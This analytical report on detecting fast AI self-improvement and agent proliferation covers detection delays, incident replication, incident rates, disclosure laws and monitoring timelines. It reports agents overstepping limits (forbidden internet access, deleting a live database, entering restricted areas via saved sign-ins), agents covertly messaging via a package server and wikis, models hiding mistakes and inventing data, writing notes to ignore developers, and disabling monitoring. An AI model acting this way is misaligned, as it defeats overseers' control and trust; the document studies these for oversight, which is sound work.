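The detection delay depends on which event counts as the start. The attack began nine days before OpenAI traced it, but agents had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May, 55 days before the trace. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff linked to a cyber evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board. Staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Even after the server failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board.

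So part of the delay arose because staff did not understand what they had already seen. Reports should give separate dates for when the first alert came, when someone understood it and when the company acted. Better sensors would shorten only the time to the first alert. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate about its own system in hindsight, and it assumes that the agents' reasoning would have revealed what they were doing. OpenAI's newer model Astra may be harder to monitor this way, because Fortune (2026) reported that the company's own tests found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour.

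Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The company had used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts for similar cases, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those tests, and the incident, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

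Outsiders found other cases themselves. After researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki to communicate, six independent investigators reported that the agents had used ten more websites in similar ways. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed its role the next day, but regarded the wiki as another example of misbehaviour it had already documented. How a company classifies an incident can therefore determine whether anyone outside hears of it.

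These delays would matter much more if agents could sustain themselves elsewhere. If an agent could copy itself on real machines as quickly as the agents did in Air and colleagues' experiment, it could spread widely in nine days.

### Checking what a report claims

Even a detailed report can be wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each record with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was the cause.

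About three in ten records therefore needed correcting, often in the details that matter most for telling the scenarios apart. For example, a wrong model name could make an incident involving an old public model look like one involving a new internal model.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the reported causes could produce the reported harm. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a matched control that left out only the blamed cause, and ran current models in both versions. The effect they measured is:

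effect of the cause = harm rate with the cause present − harm rate with it removed

In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, the cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In a rebuilt version of the incident, current models deleted the live data in about half of the sessions. The live data survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

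In the rebuilt incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. In the rebuilt Medicare case, models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. The original incident is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's agent was unusual, since other developers' models did the same when they had the same opportunity.

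Of the 72 incidents in the collection that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard. Such incidents are expected when neither scenario is under way, so even a large number of them is weak evidence about either one.

A replication can show that a cause is enough to produce an incident, but not that it produced the original one. Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs, and they filled in missing details with neutral assumptions. An investigator trying to learn why an agent acted as it did would also need its instructions, its reasoning and a record of its tool use. Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, because it can contain trade secrets or personal data.

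### Patterns that would favour each scenario

If AI is rapidly improving itself, serious incidents should cluster in one developer's newest internal models, because those models would be doing the research and gaining wider permissions. If autonomous agents are gradually spreading instead, similar incidents should appear at unrelated operators, including those that use older or open models, and should continue after any one operator shuts its agents down.

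The public record for 2026 looks more like a cluster around developers' internal models than a gradual spread. An internal research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, another was involved in one of Anthropic's cases, and the September network case involved a model still in training. But ordinary testing would produce the same pattern. Developers give their newest models hacking tasks, switch off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and keep logs that they can search later. A small firm running an open model may have nobody reading its logs.

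It would help to run the same rebuilt incidents on a developer's old and new models. If the older models cross the same boundaries as the newest one, the cluster probably reflects where the company was testing. If only the newest model crosses them, the cluster is better evidence of a change in ability or behaviour. Either way, an investigator would still need the measures of pace to tell whether AI is speeding up research.

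Incidents inside the research process are more relevant to fast self-improvement than break-ins elsewhere. Chan and colleagues include a count of AI systems' attempts to subvert research among their metrics, but they expect companies to find these attempts somewhat harder to track than researchers' time or agents' permissions.

OpenAI has since published several examples relevant to this metric. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring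 alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

These incidents are evidence about whether people can rely on automated research, but they don't show how fast it is going. They would be especially worrying if there were also signs of acceleration, because a company might then be handing more of its research to agents whose reports it could not trust.

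To tell whether agents are spreading, an investigator has to distinguish incidents that merely have a similar cause from those involving agents with a common origin. Many companies could lose databases to agents in the same month because they all gave agents access to live data. Tasks that cannot be completed as intended seem to be another shared cause. In May, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. In Anthropic's January case, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable before it entered a third party's system. Both incidents could have happened without any connection between the agents. Matching instructions, memory files or stolen credentials at unrelated operators would be much stronger evidence of spread than similar behavior, particularly if network traffic linked the hosts.

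Investigators should also count operators separately from victims. In this case, eleven websites had messages from unfamiliar agents. The people who run the sites might think such agents are widespread, but investigators attributed these agents to one company.

### Why raw counts mislead

Published totals differ widely because they count different things. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted about 339 loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days to 7 August 2026 (11.3 a day), more than Wang and colleagues collected for January 2025 to October 2026. Manifold's ledger lists 59 incidents over 15 months. In November, California's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" at OpenAI alone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these were cases where OpenAI, by its own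 count, had lost control of agents during testing. They were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the state's claims.

A trend within one series can mislead too. The number of reported incidents is roughly:

reported incidents = agent-hours × incidents per agent-hour × share discovered × share reported

Suppose agent-hours double while a company searches its logs more carefully and finds 40 per cent of incidents instead of 20 per cent. The number of reported incidents will quadruple even if agents behave as before.

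All three of the other factors probably changed in 2026. OpenAI's research agents were working far more hours by mid-August than in the spring. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to look for similar cases. In September, OpenAI adopted a procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected incident for possible disclosure, which should raise the share of incidents that become public.

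The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's August figure was a record, but it was only about 8 per cent above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the totals are about 315 for March and 339 for August. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 26, slightly more than the 24 here, if incidents were independent and occurred at a steady rate. If agent use grew by more than about 8 per cent between March and August, reported incidents per agent-hour fell.

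Incident counts also can't be used to compare models without the number of runs for each model. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 actions in which models tried to get results through social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two. If testers had observed Mythos 5 in 170 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20, both models would have the same rate of one action per 10 runs.

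### Incidents per agent-hour

The remedy is to divide incidents by the amount of agent activity:

incident rate = incidents ÷ agent-hours

About 30,000 agents running continuously on Anthropic's main research platform would run for a total of 21.6 million agent-hours in a 30-day month. If the platform had one serious incident in that month, the rate would be about 0.05 per million agent-hours. A second developer with five incidents and ten times as many agent-hours would have a lower rate.

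Serious incidents are too rare to reveal a change quickly. If agent-hours stay constant and the true rate doubles, it would take about 12 incidents in the first period and 24 in the second for the difference to equal two standard errors. An increase from two incidents to four could easily be chance. Companies should therefore also count less serious events that happen more often, such as blocked attempts to reach the internet or use a credential without permission. This count would include the unused email scripts.

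The overall incident rate can rise even when no kind of agent becomes less safe. Suppose agents without internet access cause one incident per million hours and agents with access cause ten. If the share of hours with access rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises from 1.9 to 3.7 per million. Companies should report separate rates for each model, for each level of access, and for training, testing, internal work and customer use. Faster agents also do more in each hour, so incidents per million tool actions would be a useful second measure.

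No developer is known to have published both incidents and agent-hours for the same group of agents. OpenAI has compared its agents' hours with its researchers', and Anthropic has given the number of its agents running at once, but neither figure covers the same agents and dates as the company's incident disclosures. California's total of 80 also lacks a matching figure for agent activity. It is possible that nobody has these figures for agents running open models on private machines.

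Developers could start with their own internal agents, since they already hold most of those records. They would also need to estimate how many incidents their searches miss. One method is to plant known examples in the logs. If a search finds 30 of 40 planted cases, it probably finds about 75 per cent of real incidents that resemble them. Anthropic's missed case shows why developers should spread the planted examples across every set of transcripts, including those from runs that staff believe had no internet access.

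### What the law requires

The legal duties cover only some of this information. The table compares them with OpenAI's voluntary procedure.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Internal models and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | State emergency services office | Internal use can count, but the definition excludes some tests |
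| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | State authorities | Probably similar to California |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter in force since August 2025 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | EU AI Office and national authorities | Unclear for models that never reach the market |
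| OpenAI's procedure, announced in September 2026 | 6 business days for clear cases, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex ones | The public | Includes training, testing and deployment |

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That could cover agents that disable monitoring during ordinary internal work, but the developer is the first to judge how much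 the risk has increased.

SB 53 separately requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries could help a government follow internal deployment, but they cover assessments of risk rather than records of incidents.

New York modelled the final version of its law largely on California's, so despite its shorter deadline, the New York law may not cover many more kinds of incident. The European code covers some lesser harms, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki filled with agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories. The Act behind the code mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear whether it applies to a research prototype kept in-house by its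 developer.

OpenAI's procedure covers more kinds of misbehaviour and makes the results public, but the company decides what to disclose. Employees who disagree can appeal internally to senior leadership. One of the six incidents it disclosed in September 2026 was from October 2025.

None of the deadlines in the table starts when the incident happens. Anthropic could not have reported its January case before finding it in August. A deadline that starts on discovery also gives a company no reason to search harder. In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline that started the day it learned of the access. It might have met a 15-day deadline, but the Australian government would still have heard nothing for most of the summer.

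Confidential reports also leave outside researchers without the data to calculate incident rates. Governments could collect incident counts and agent-hours together and publish industry-wide totals, as Chan and colleagues suggest for subversion incidents. The totals would protect companies' secrets but could hide a cluster of incidents at one developer. Officials receiving the reports would still need to examine each company's figures.

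## Weighing several signs together

Someone watching for both scenarios may see a steeper capability trend in public tests, a developer's account of its compute use and a report of linked agents from cloud hosts. None of these would be decisive alone, but Bayes' rule can combine them. The calculation is the same as for a single sign, except that the watcher multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the likelihoods of all the signs under that scenario before rescaling.

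The cases below are invented, and all their figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative probability | Neither | Fast only | Distributed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Capability trend doubles its pace | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Internal inference jumps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Linked agent traffic at three unrelated providers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

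If the watcher looks for a sign and doesn't find it, the factor is one minus the figure in the table. For example, the factor for absent traffic is 0.98 if neither scenario is under way and 0.5 if agents are proliferating. For now, suppose the watcher can see all three signs and that they are independent once the true possibility is known.

### Three worked cases

In the first case, capabilities start improving twice as fast and internal inference rises sharply, but there is no linked traffic.

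| First case (illustrative) | Multiplication | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.01323 | 34% |
| Fast only | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.02352 | 60% |
| Distributed only | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00030 | 1% |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.00240 | 6% |

The products are small because any exact combination of signs is unlikely, and only their relative sizes matter. The two signs together are 32 times as likely under fast self-improvement alone as under neither. But "neither" was 18 times as likely before considering the signs, so fast self-improvement alone ends up less than twice as likely as "neither".

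In the second case, the watcher finds only the linked traffic.

| Second case (illustrative) | Multiplication | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.01197 | 46% |
| Fast only | 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.00008 | 0.3% |
| Distributed only | 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.01330 | 52% |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.00040 | 2% |

In the third, all three signs appear.

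| Third case (illustrative) | Multiplication | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.00027 | 8% |
| Fast only | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.00048 | 14% |
| Distributed only | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00030 | 9% |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.00240 | 70% |

"Both" rises from 1 per cent to 70 per cent because each of the other possibilities makes at least one of the signs improbable. A watcher in the first case might move to the third if the traffic appears a month later. They should then replace the factor for absent traffic with the factor for observed traffic, because keeping both factors would count the traffic as both absent and present.

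### When two signs are really one

The multiplication is correct only if each new sign adds information. Suppose a developer receives a large batch of chips and trains a bigger model, which steepens the capability trend. Its staff then use that model heavily, which raises internal inference. Both signs have the same ordinary cause, so the second is expected once the first has appeared.

The correct figure for the second sign is its probability given both the scenario and the first sign. In the extreme case, once the trend has doubled its pace, a jump in internal inference is equally probable under all four possibilities and so does not affect the result. The first case then comes to 38 per cent for fast self-improvement only and 57 per cent for neither, which reverses the order. A milder assumption also reverses it. If the doubled pace raises the probability of the jump from 0.3 to 0.6 when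 AI research is not speeding itself up, the result is 44 per cent for fast self-improvement only and 50 per cent for neither.

Reading metrics together, as Chan and colleagues recommend, helps only when the metrics have different weaknesses. If two metrics both rise whenever a developer buys chips, they share a weakness, and a third like them would add little.

Reports can also depend on one another. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's 2005 report, examines why American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Almost all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also criticised the president's short daily briefings, because frequent reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came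 from the same source.

The same mistake would be easy to make with agent traffic. If one security firm finds the linked traffic and two news outlets report it, a careless watcher might count the articles as separate discoveries. In the second case, counting the traffic twice raises the probability of distributed proliferation from 52 to 94 per cent. Tracing each report to the original observation prevents this.

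A watcher should also record which report supplied each factor, so that the watcher can remove it later. The commission found that information from a known fabricator stayed in use because nobody had recalled it. Wang and colleagues found that AI incident records often need correcting too, and a correction doesn't help if the old figure stays in the calculation.

### Changing the starting probabilities

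Nobody knows the right starting probabilities, so the next table repeats the three cases for a sceptic who starts with "neither" at 0.99 and a more worried observer who starts with it at 0.70. The other three possibilities keep the same proportions to one another.

| Starting probability of neither (illustrative) | First case | Second case | Third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Neither 85%, fast only 14% | Neither 91%, distributed only 9% | Neither 48%, both 39% |
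| 0.90 | Fast only 60%, neither 34% | Distributed only 52%, neither 46% | Both 70%, fast only 14% |
| 0.70 | Fast only 79%, neither 12% | Distributed only 79%, neither 18% | Both 74%, fast only 15% |

In the first two cases, a conclusion that something is under way, or that either scenario is "more likely than not", would depend largely on what the observer believed beforehand. In the first case, fast self-improvement becomes more likely than "neither" only if "neither" started out less than 32 times as likely. In the second case, the limit for distributed proliferation alone is 25 times, and the original assumptions made "neither" 22.5 times as likely.

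The signs are much better at showing which scenario to worry about. In the first case, "distributed proliferation only" would have had to start more than 60 times as likely as "fast self-improvement only" to end up the more likely of the two. In the second, "fast self-improvement only" would have had to start more than 200 times as likely as "distributed proliferation only". People who disagree about the overall danger could still agree on where to look next.

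The third case is more robust, because "both" ends up more likely than "neither" unless "neither" was more than 800 times as likely to begin with. But this result depends on the three signs being independent. Dropping the factor for internal inference lowers the probability of "both" from 70 to 55 per cent.

### What a missing sign means

In the first case, the absence of linked traffic halved the products for "distributed proliferation" and "both", on the assumption that somebody was comparing records across providers. If nobody was, the absence of a report carries no information, so its factor should be 1 for every possibility, and the probability of "both" rises from 6 to 11 per cent.

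Partial coverage falls in between. If the observer would catch a fraction c of the cases in which a sign appears, and p is the sign's probability under a given scenario, then:

probability of no report = 1 − c × p

If proliferation is under way, the traffic has a 50 per cent chance of appearing. A watcher with full coverage would then have a 50 per cent chance of seeing nothing, and one with a fifth of that coverage would have a 90 per cent chance. Without proliferation, the second watcher would see nothing 99.6 per cent of the time, so that watcher's failure to see anything is only weak evidence against proliferation. Any statement that nobody has found a sign should therefore include an estimate of coverage.

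Coverage matters even more for research inside companies. Toner and colleagues describe how AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. The calculation for the second case assumed that the watcher had checked the capability trend and internal inference and found both normal. That gave a total chance of fast self-improvement, alone or with proliferation, of about 2 per cent. The chance rises to 6 per cent if the developer keeps its inference figures private, and to 14 per cent if the public capability trend also leaves out the developer's best models. It rises because the watcher has less evidence against a hidden acceleration, even though the traffic hasn't changed.

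Analysts can take this too far. In November 1990, US agencies had detected no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and thought Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had hidden a large programme and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. According to *Case Study*, some analysts then began to treat contradictory information as proof of further concealment.

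For example, Iraq was buying aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. After the war, investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

Probability theory rules out this way of reasoning. If finding a sign would make a scenario more likely, looking for it and not finding it must make the scenario less likely. The effect may be tiny where concealment is easy, but failing to find the sign can't make the scenario more likely. A company's denial that its research is speeding up may be almost worthless as evidence, because a company with something to hide would deny it too. If so, the denial should leave the odds roughly where they were.

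### Figures that companies want to shape

When a company reports a figure about itself, the watcher has observed only the company's statement, so the calculation should use the probability that the company would make that statement. Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish strong test results willingly and perhaps leave out weak ones. They also warn that companies might understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. The same developer could have reason to emphasize strong results to investors and to understate automation to a regulator.

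Suppose, again for illustration, that a company seeking investment always announces a real jump in internal inference, and also announces a jump half the time when none has happened. The probability of an announcement is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 without fast self-improvement and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 with it. The likelihood ratio falls from about 2.7 to 1.4, and the probabilities in the first case become 45 per cent for fast self-improvement alone and 49 per cent for neither fast self-improvement nor gradual spread.

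Now suppose the company fears regulation and denies half of its real jumps, but never invents one. Its denial is then only 1.4 times as probable without fast self-improvement as with it, compared with 3.5 times for an honest company. Its admission keeps the full likelihood ratio of 2.7, because it would not admit to a jump that hadn't happened. The company's statements therefore deserve more weight when they go against its interest.

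Comparing what a developer tells investors with what it tells regulators might reveal some of the distortion, but having someone else take the measurements is a better remedy. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups could corroborate company results, or that developers could pay outside organisations to collect data by a standard method, for instance by surveying researchers.

### When one process feeds the other

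In the "both" case, fast self-improvement can make distributed proliferation more likely. A laboratory whose research is accelerating might learn to run capable models much more cheaply. If it released those models, or competitors copied the methods, an agent elsewhere could pay for its own inference with less income or run on hardware that is easier to find. The starting probabilities above already reflect some connection of this kind, since they imply a 17 per cent chance of distributed proliferation if fast self-improvement is under way and a 4 per cent chance if it isn't.

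The result in the third case depends heavily on the assumption about how strongly one process leads to the other. If the two processes were unrelated, with each as likely overall as before, the probability of "both" would start at 0.003 and end at 38 per cent after the same three signs. If half of all cases of fast self-improvement also involved proliferation, it would start at 0.03 and end at 89 per cent.

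Fast self-improvement and the spread of autonomous agents may not be strongly linked. Toner and colleagues point out that rapid automation could widen the gap between a company's internal models and the open-weight models available to everyone. The company's advances would then stay on its own machines, at least for a while. Experts at their workshop also disagreed about whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. Some thought it obviously would, while others expected AI systems to need costly data and practice in each new field. If so, a model excellent at designing experiments might still be poor at earning money or keeping a rented server.

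If a laboratory's acceleration is increasing outside spread by producing cheaper models, the spread should increase after those models or methods become available, and the agents should be using them. Linked agents running on a two-year-old open model would be weak evidence that the laboratory's recent acceleration had caused the spread, even if both were happening.

One process can also produce the signs of the other. An unauthorised population of agents inside a developer would raise internal inference without improving any model. Agents that spread with their owners' permission could earn money for a developer, which could then buy more chips and progress faster by ordinary means. A watcher who takes these routes seriously should raise the figures for the first two signs in the "distributed only" column, which would make the third case point less clearly to both processes.

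### Choosing the next observation

A dramatic sign may not be worth waiting for. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. It scores each question by its value of information, which depends on how far the answer would move a forecast and how likely that answer is. An event that would transform someone's view therefore scores poorly if it almost certainly won't happen.

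The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The team used the interviews to write 75 questions about events that might happen before then, and eight superforecasters judged how each answer would affect their forecasts. Among the compared questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But answering the highest-scoring question would have removed, on average, only about 6 per cent of the uncertainty.

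The comparison rests on very quick judgements by only eight people, and nobody can yet check whether they will change their minds as they predicted. The study was also about extinction, not about which of two processes is under way. But its method of ranking questions applies to the cases here.

In the first case, the total chance of fast self-improvement was 66 per cent. The next table compares three possible observations, again with invented figures. The last column shows the average size of the change, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

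| Next observation (illustrative) | Probability with / without fast self-improvement | Chance of fast self-improvement if seen | If not seen | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors find that progress stays fast after they allow for chips and staff | 0.7 / 0.1 | 93% | 39% | 27 points |
| Another benchmark record | 0.95 / 0.90 | 67% | 49% | 2 points |
| A developer publishes proof of a self-sustaining loop | 0.02 / 0.0002 | 99% | 65% | 1 point |

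The audit is the best choice because either result would matter. It would also address the main weakness of the first case, which is that new chips may have caused both signs. Published proof would be more convincing, but a watcher who waited for it would probably learn nothing.

In the second case, a host could suspend one of the linked accounts and see whether another copy replaces it without outside instructions. If the probability of a replacement is 0.6 with proliferation and 0.05 without it, a replacement would raise the total chance of proliferation from 53 to 93 per cent. No replacement would lower it to 32 per cent.

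### Acting before the answer is clear

A watcher can often justify a cheap precaution long before knowing which possibility is true. The simplest rule is to act when:

probability of the scenario > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

Suppose a precaution causes a loss of 1 unit but would prevent a loss of 20 units if the scenario were real. It is worth taking if the probability of the scenario is above 5 per cent. A long halt to training that caused a loss of 12 units and prevented the same loss of 20 would be worth it only above 60 per cent. These figures are also illustrative.

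In the first case, the total chance of fast self-improvement is 66 per cent, which is enough to justify the halt. If internal inference adds no information, the chance is only 42 per cent, which is too low for the halt. The precaution is justified either way, even for the sceptic who initially gave "neither" a probability of 0.99 and gives no weight to internal inference, because that person's estimate is still 6 per cent. Likewise, the sceptic's total chance of proliferation in the second case is about 9 per cent.

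For fast self-improvement, suitable precautions might be to preserve the developer's research and compute records and agree on an emergency plan. Toner and colleagues include emergency plans for sudden capability gains among the measures people would be unlikely to regret, along with better protection against cyberattacks. For proliferation, providers could save their logs and connection records before suspending any account.

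The whole procedure can fit on one page, written before the next figures arrive:

1. Record the four starting probabilities and the likelihoods, and name who could have seen each missing sign.
2. Repeat the calculation with the most doubtful sign removed and with a sceptic's starting probabilities.
3. Name the obtainable observation with the largest average effect, who will make it, and how each result would change the odds.
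4. Choose a precaution that is worth its cost in every version of the calculation, and start it without waiting for that observation.

In the first case, the third entry would be the audit, with 93 per cent written next to one result and 39 per cent next to the other. The fourth would be an order to keep the records the auditors will need.

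## Choosing monitoring that gives warning in time

A warning helps only if people still have time to act on it. Any monitoring arrangement therefore has to pass this test:

detection delay + time to decide + time to act < time until nobody can stop the process

Time to respond starts running out when self-improvement or the spread of agents begins, and whatever remains after detection has to cover both deciding and acting. A cruder alarm that sounds early may therefore be worth using despite its mistakes, because even an alarm that is always right is useless if it sounds too late to act.

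### A population that keeps doubling

Suppose a population of agents starts at 10 and doubles every T days, investigators notice it at 1,000, and it becomes too large to remove at 100,000. Each hundredfold increase takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, so the population grows unnoticed for about 6.6T days, and investigators then have about another 6.6T days to respond.

| Doubling time | From 10 to 1,000, unnoticed | From 1,000 to 100,000, the response window |
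|---|---|---|
| One week | 46 days | 46 days |
| Three days | 20 days | 20 days |
| One day | 6.6 days | 6.6 days |

If providers needed 30 days to compare records, agree on what they had found and remove the agents, they would succeed against weekly doubling and fail against the other two.

Better detection adds the same number of doublings to the response window however fast the population grows. Noticing the population at 100 agents instead of 1,000 adds 3.3 doublings, which is 23 days if the population doubles weekly but only about three days if it doubles daily. Slowing the spread helps more when growth is fast, because making each doubling take twice as long also doubles the response window. Closing exposed model servers could therefore give people more time to respond even if it didn't stop any agent permanently.

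The upper limit depends on how quickly people can remove agents. If responders can remove R agents a day, the population outgrows them once its size exceeds:

R × T ÷ ln 2

If the population doubles weekly, a limit of 100,000 agents implies that responders can remove about 9,900 a day. If it doubled daily, the same responders would lose ground once it passed about 14,300 agents, which would happen less than four days after investigators noticed it. The 6.6 days in the table is therefore too high unless removal also speeds up.

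Nobody knows what a realistic doubling time would be. In Air and colleagues' experiment, copies took under an hour to set up, but the conditions were much easier than agents would face outside the laboratory. Manifold's ledger has a median delay of 70 days between harm and disclosure, which would be too slow for every row of the table.

### A research programme that speeds up

For fast self-improvement, outsiders following a capability index would need about five months to recognise a doubled pace, even under favourable assumptions. A developer could find out sooner by testing the latest saved version of its models every week, but one reading would not be enough to tell a change of pace from noise. If readings scattered around the trend by one index point, as in the outsiders' case, the developer would need 11 readings over ten weeks. Halving the scatter would reduce this to seven readings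 over six weeks.

Suppose people have 26 weeks after the pace changes to stop the process, and need six of those weeks to decide and act. Outsiders would finish acting after about 27 weeks, just too late, while the developer would finish after 16, with ten weeks to spare.

The outsiders' position gets worse if the pace keeps rising. The tenfold increase in a year and a half that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe would mean the pace doubled about every five and a half months. Outsiders would confirm the first doubling only when the second was almost complete.

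### Six places to watch from

The table compares six monitoring arrangements. The delays are rough, and some rest on very few cases.

| Arrangement | What it sees of fast self-improvement | What it sees of proliferation | Delay | Who can act | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own logs | Pace, compute and AI's share of the work | Agents on the developer's machines and accounts | Minutes for an alert, weeks for a trend | The developer | Copies elsewhere; alerts that staff misread |
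| Embedded evaluators | The same records, within an agreed scope | Unauthorised agents inside the developer | Weeks to months | The developer; others once evaluators publish | Whatever the scope leaves out |
| Periodic audits and reports to government | Pace and compute, if the rules ask for them | Reported incidents | Months to over a year | Regulators with legal powers | Fast changes between reports |
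| Cloud and model providers | How many chips a customer rents | Accounts, payments, linked requests | Hours for one account, longer across companies | Each provider, on its own service | Other providers; private machines |
| Network defenders and victims | Almost nothing | Break-ins, stolen chips, agents that return | Minutes to months | The machine's owner | Agents that do no visible harm |
| Outside estimates from benchmarks and power use | Progress of public models, new data centres | Almost nothing | About five months at best | Governments, indirectly | Unreleased models; the cause of a change |

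No monitoring arrangement covers both scenarios well. Developers can detect fast self-improvement much sooner than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose from reporting it. Evaluators embedded in the company are the obvious partner because they can read the same records without depending on the company's summary. Monitoring the spread of autonomous agents requires providers and network defenders, who see parts of it early but can shut down only the part on their own systems.

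Chan and colleagues divide the work similarly, with governments collecting the sensitive figures and outsiders starting from public estimates of headcount and compute.

### How late the public learned of a real acceleration

METR's 2026 measurement of the pace of progress inside Anthropic is the best evidence so far on what deep access can achieve. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with data on compute, training and unreleased models. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

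METR published these findings on 5 November, about thirteen months after the trend changed. Part of the delay was unavoidable because a change of pace takes time to show, but outsiders also lacked access to the most informative models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have seen one jump and otherwise no change of rate. The five-month estimate assumes that outsiders can test the best models, so in practice they may take much longer to detect a change.

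Anthropic's twofold threshold, which was supposed to give early warning, also worked slowly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July, which would have used up more than half of the 26 weeks in the example above.

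*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August risk report, which METR read, put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public version, which put the speed-up below two, gave little hint of this. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A reader would probably react very differently to "about two" than to "less than two", although the numbers are almost the same.

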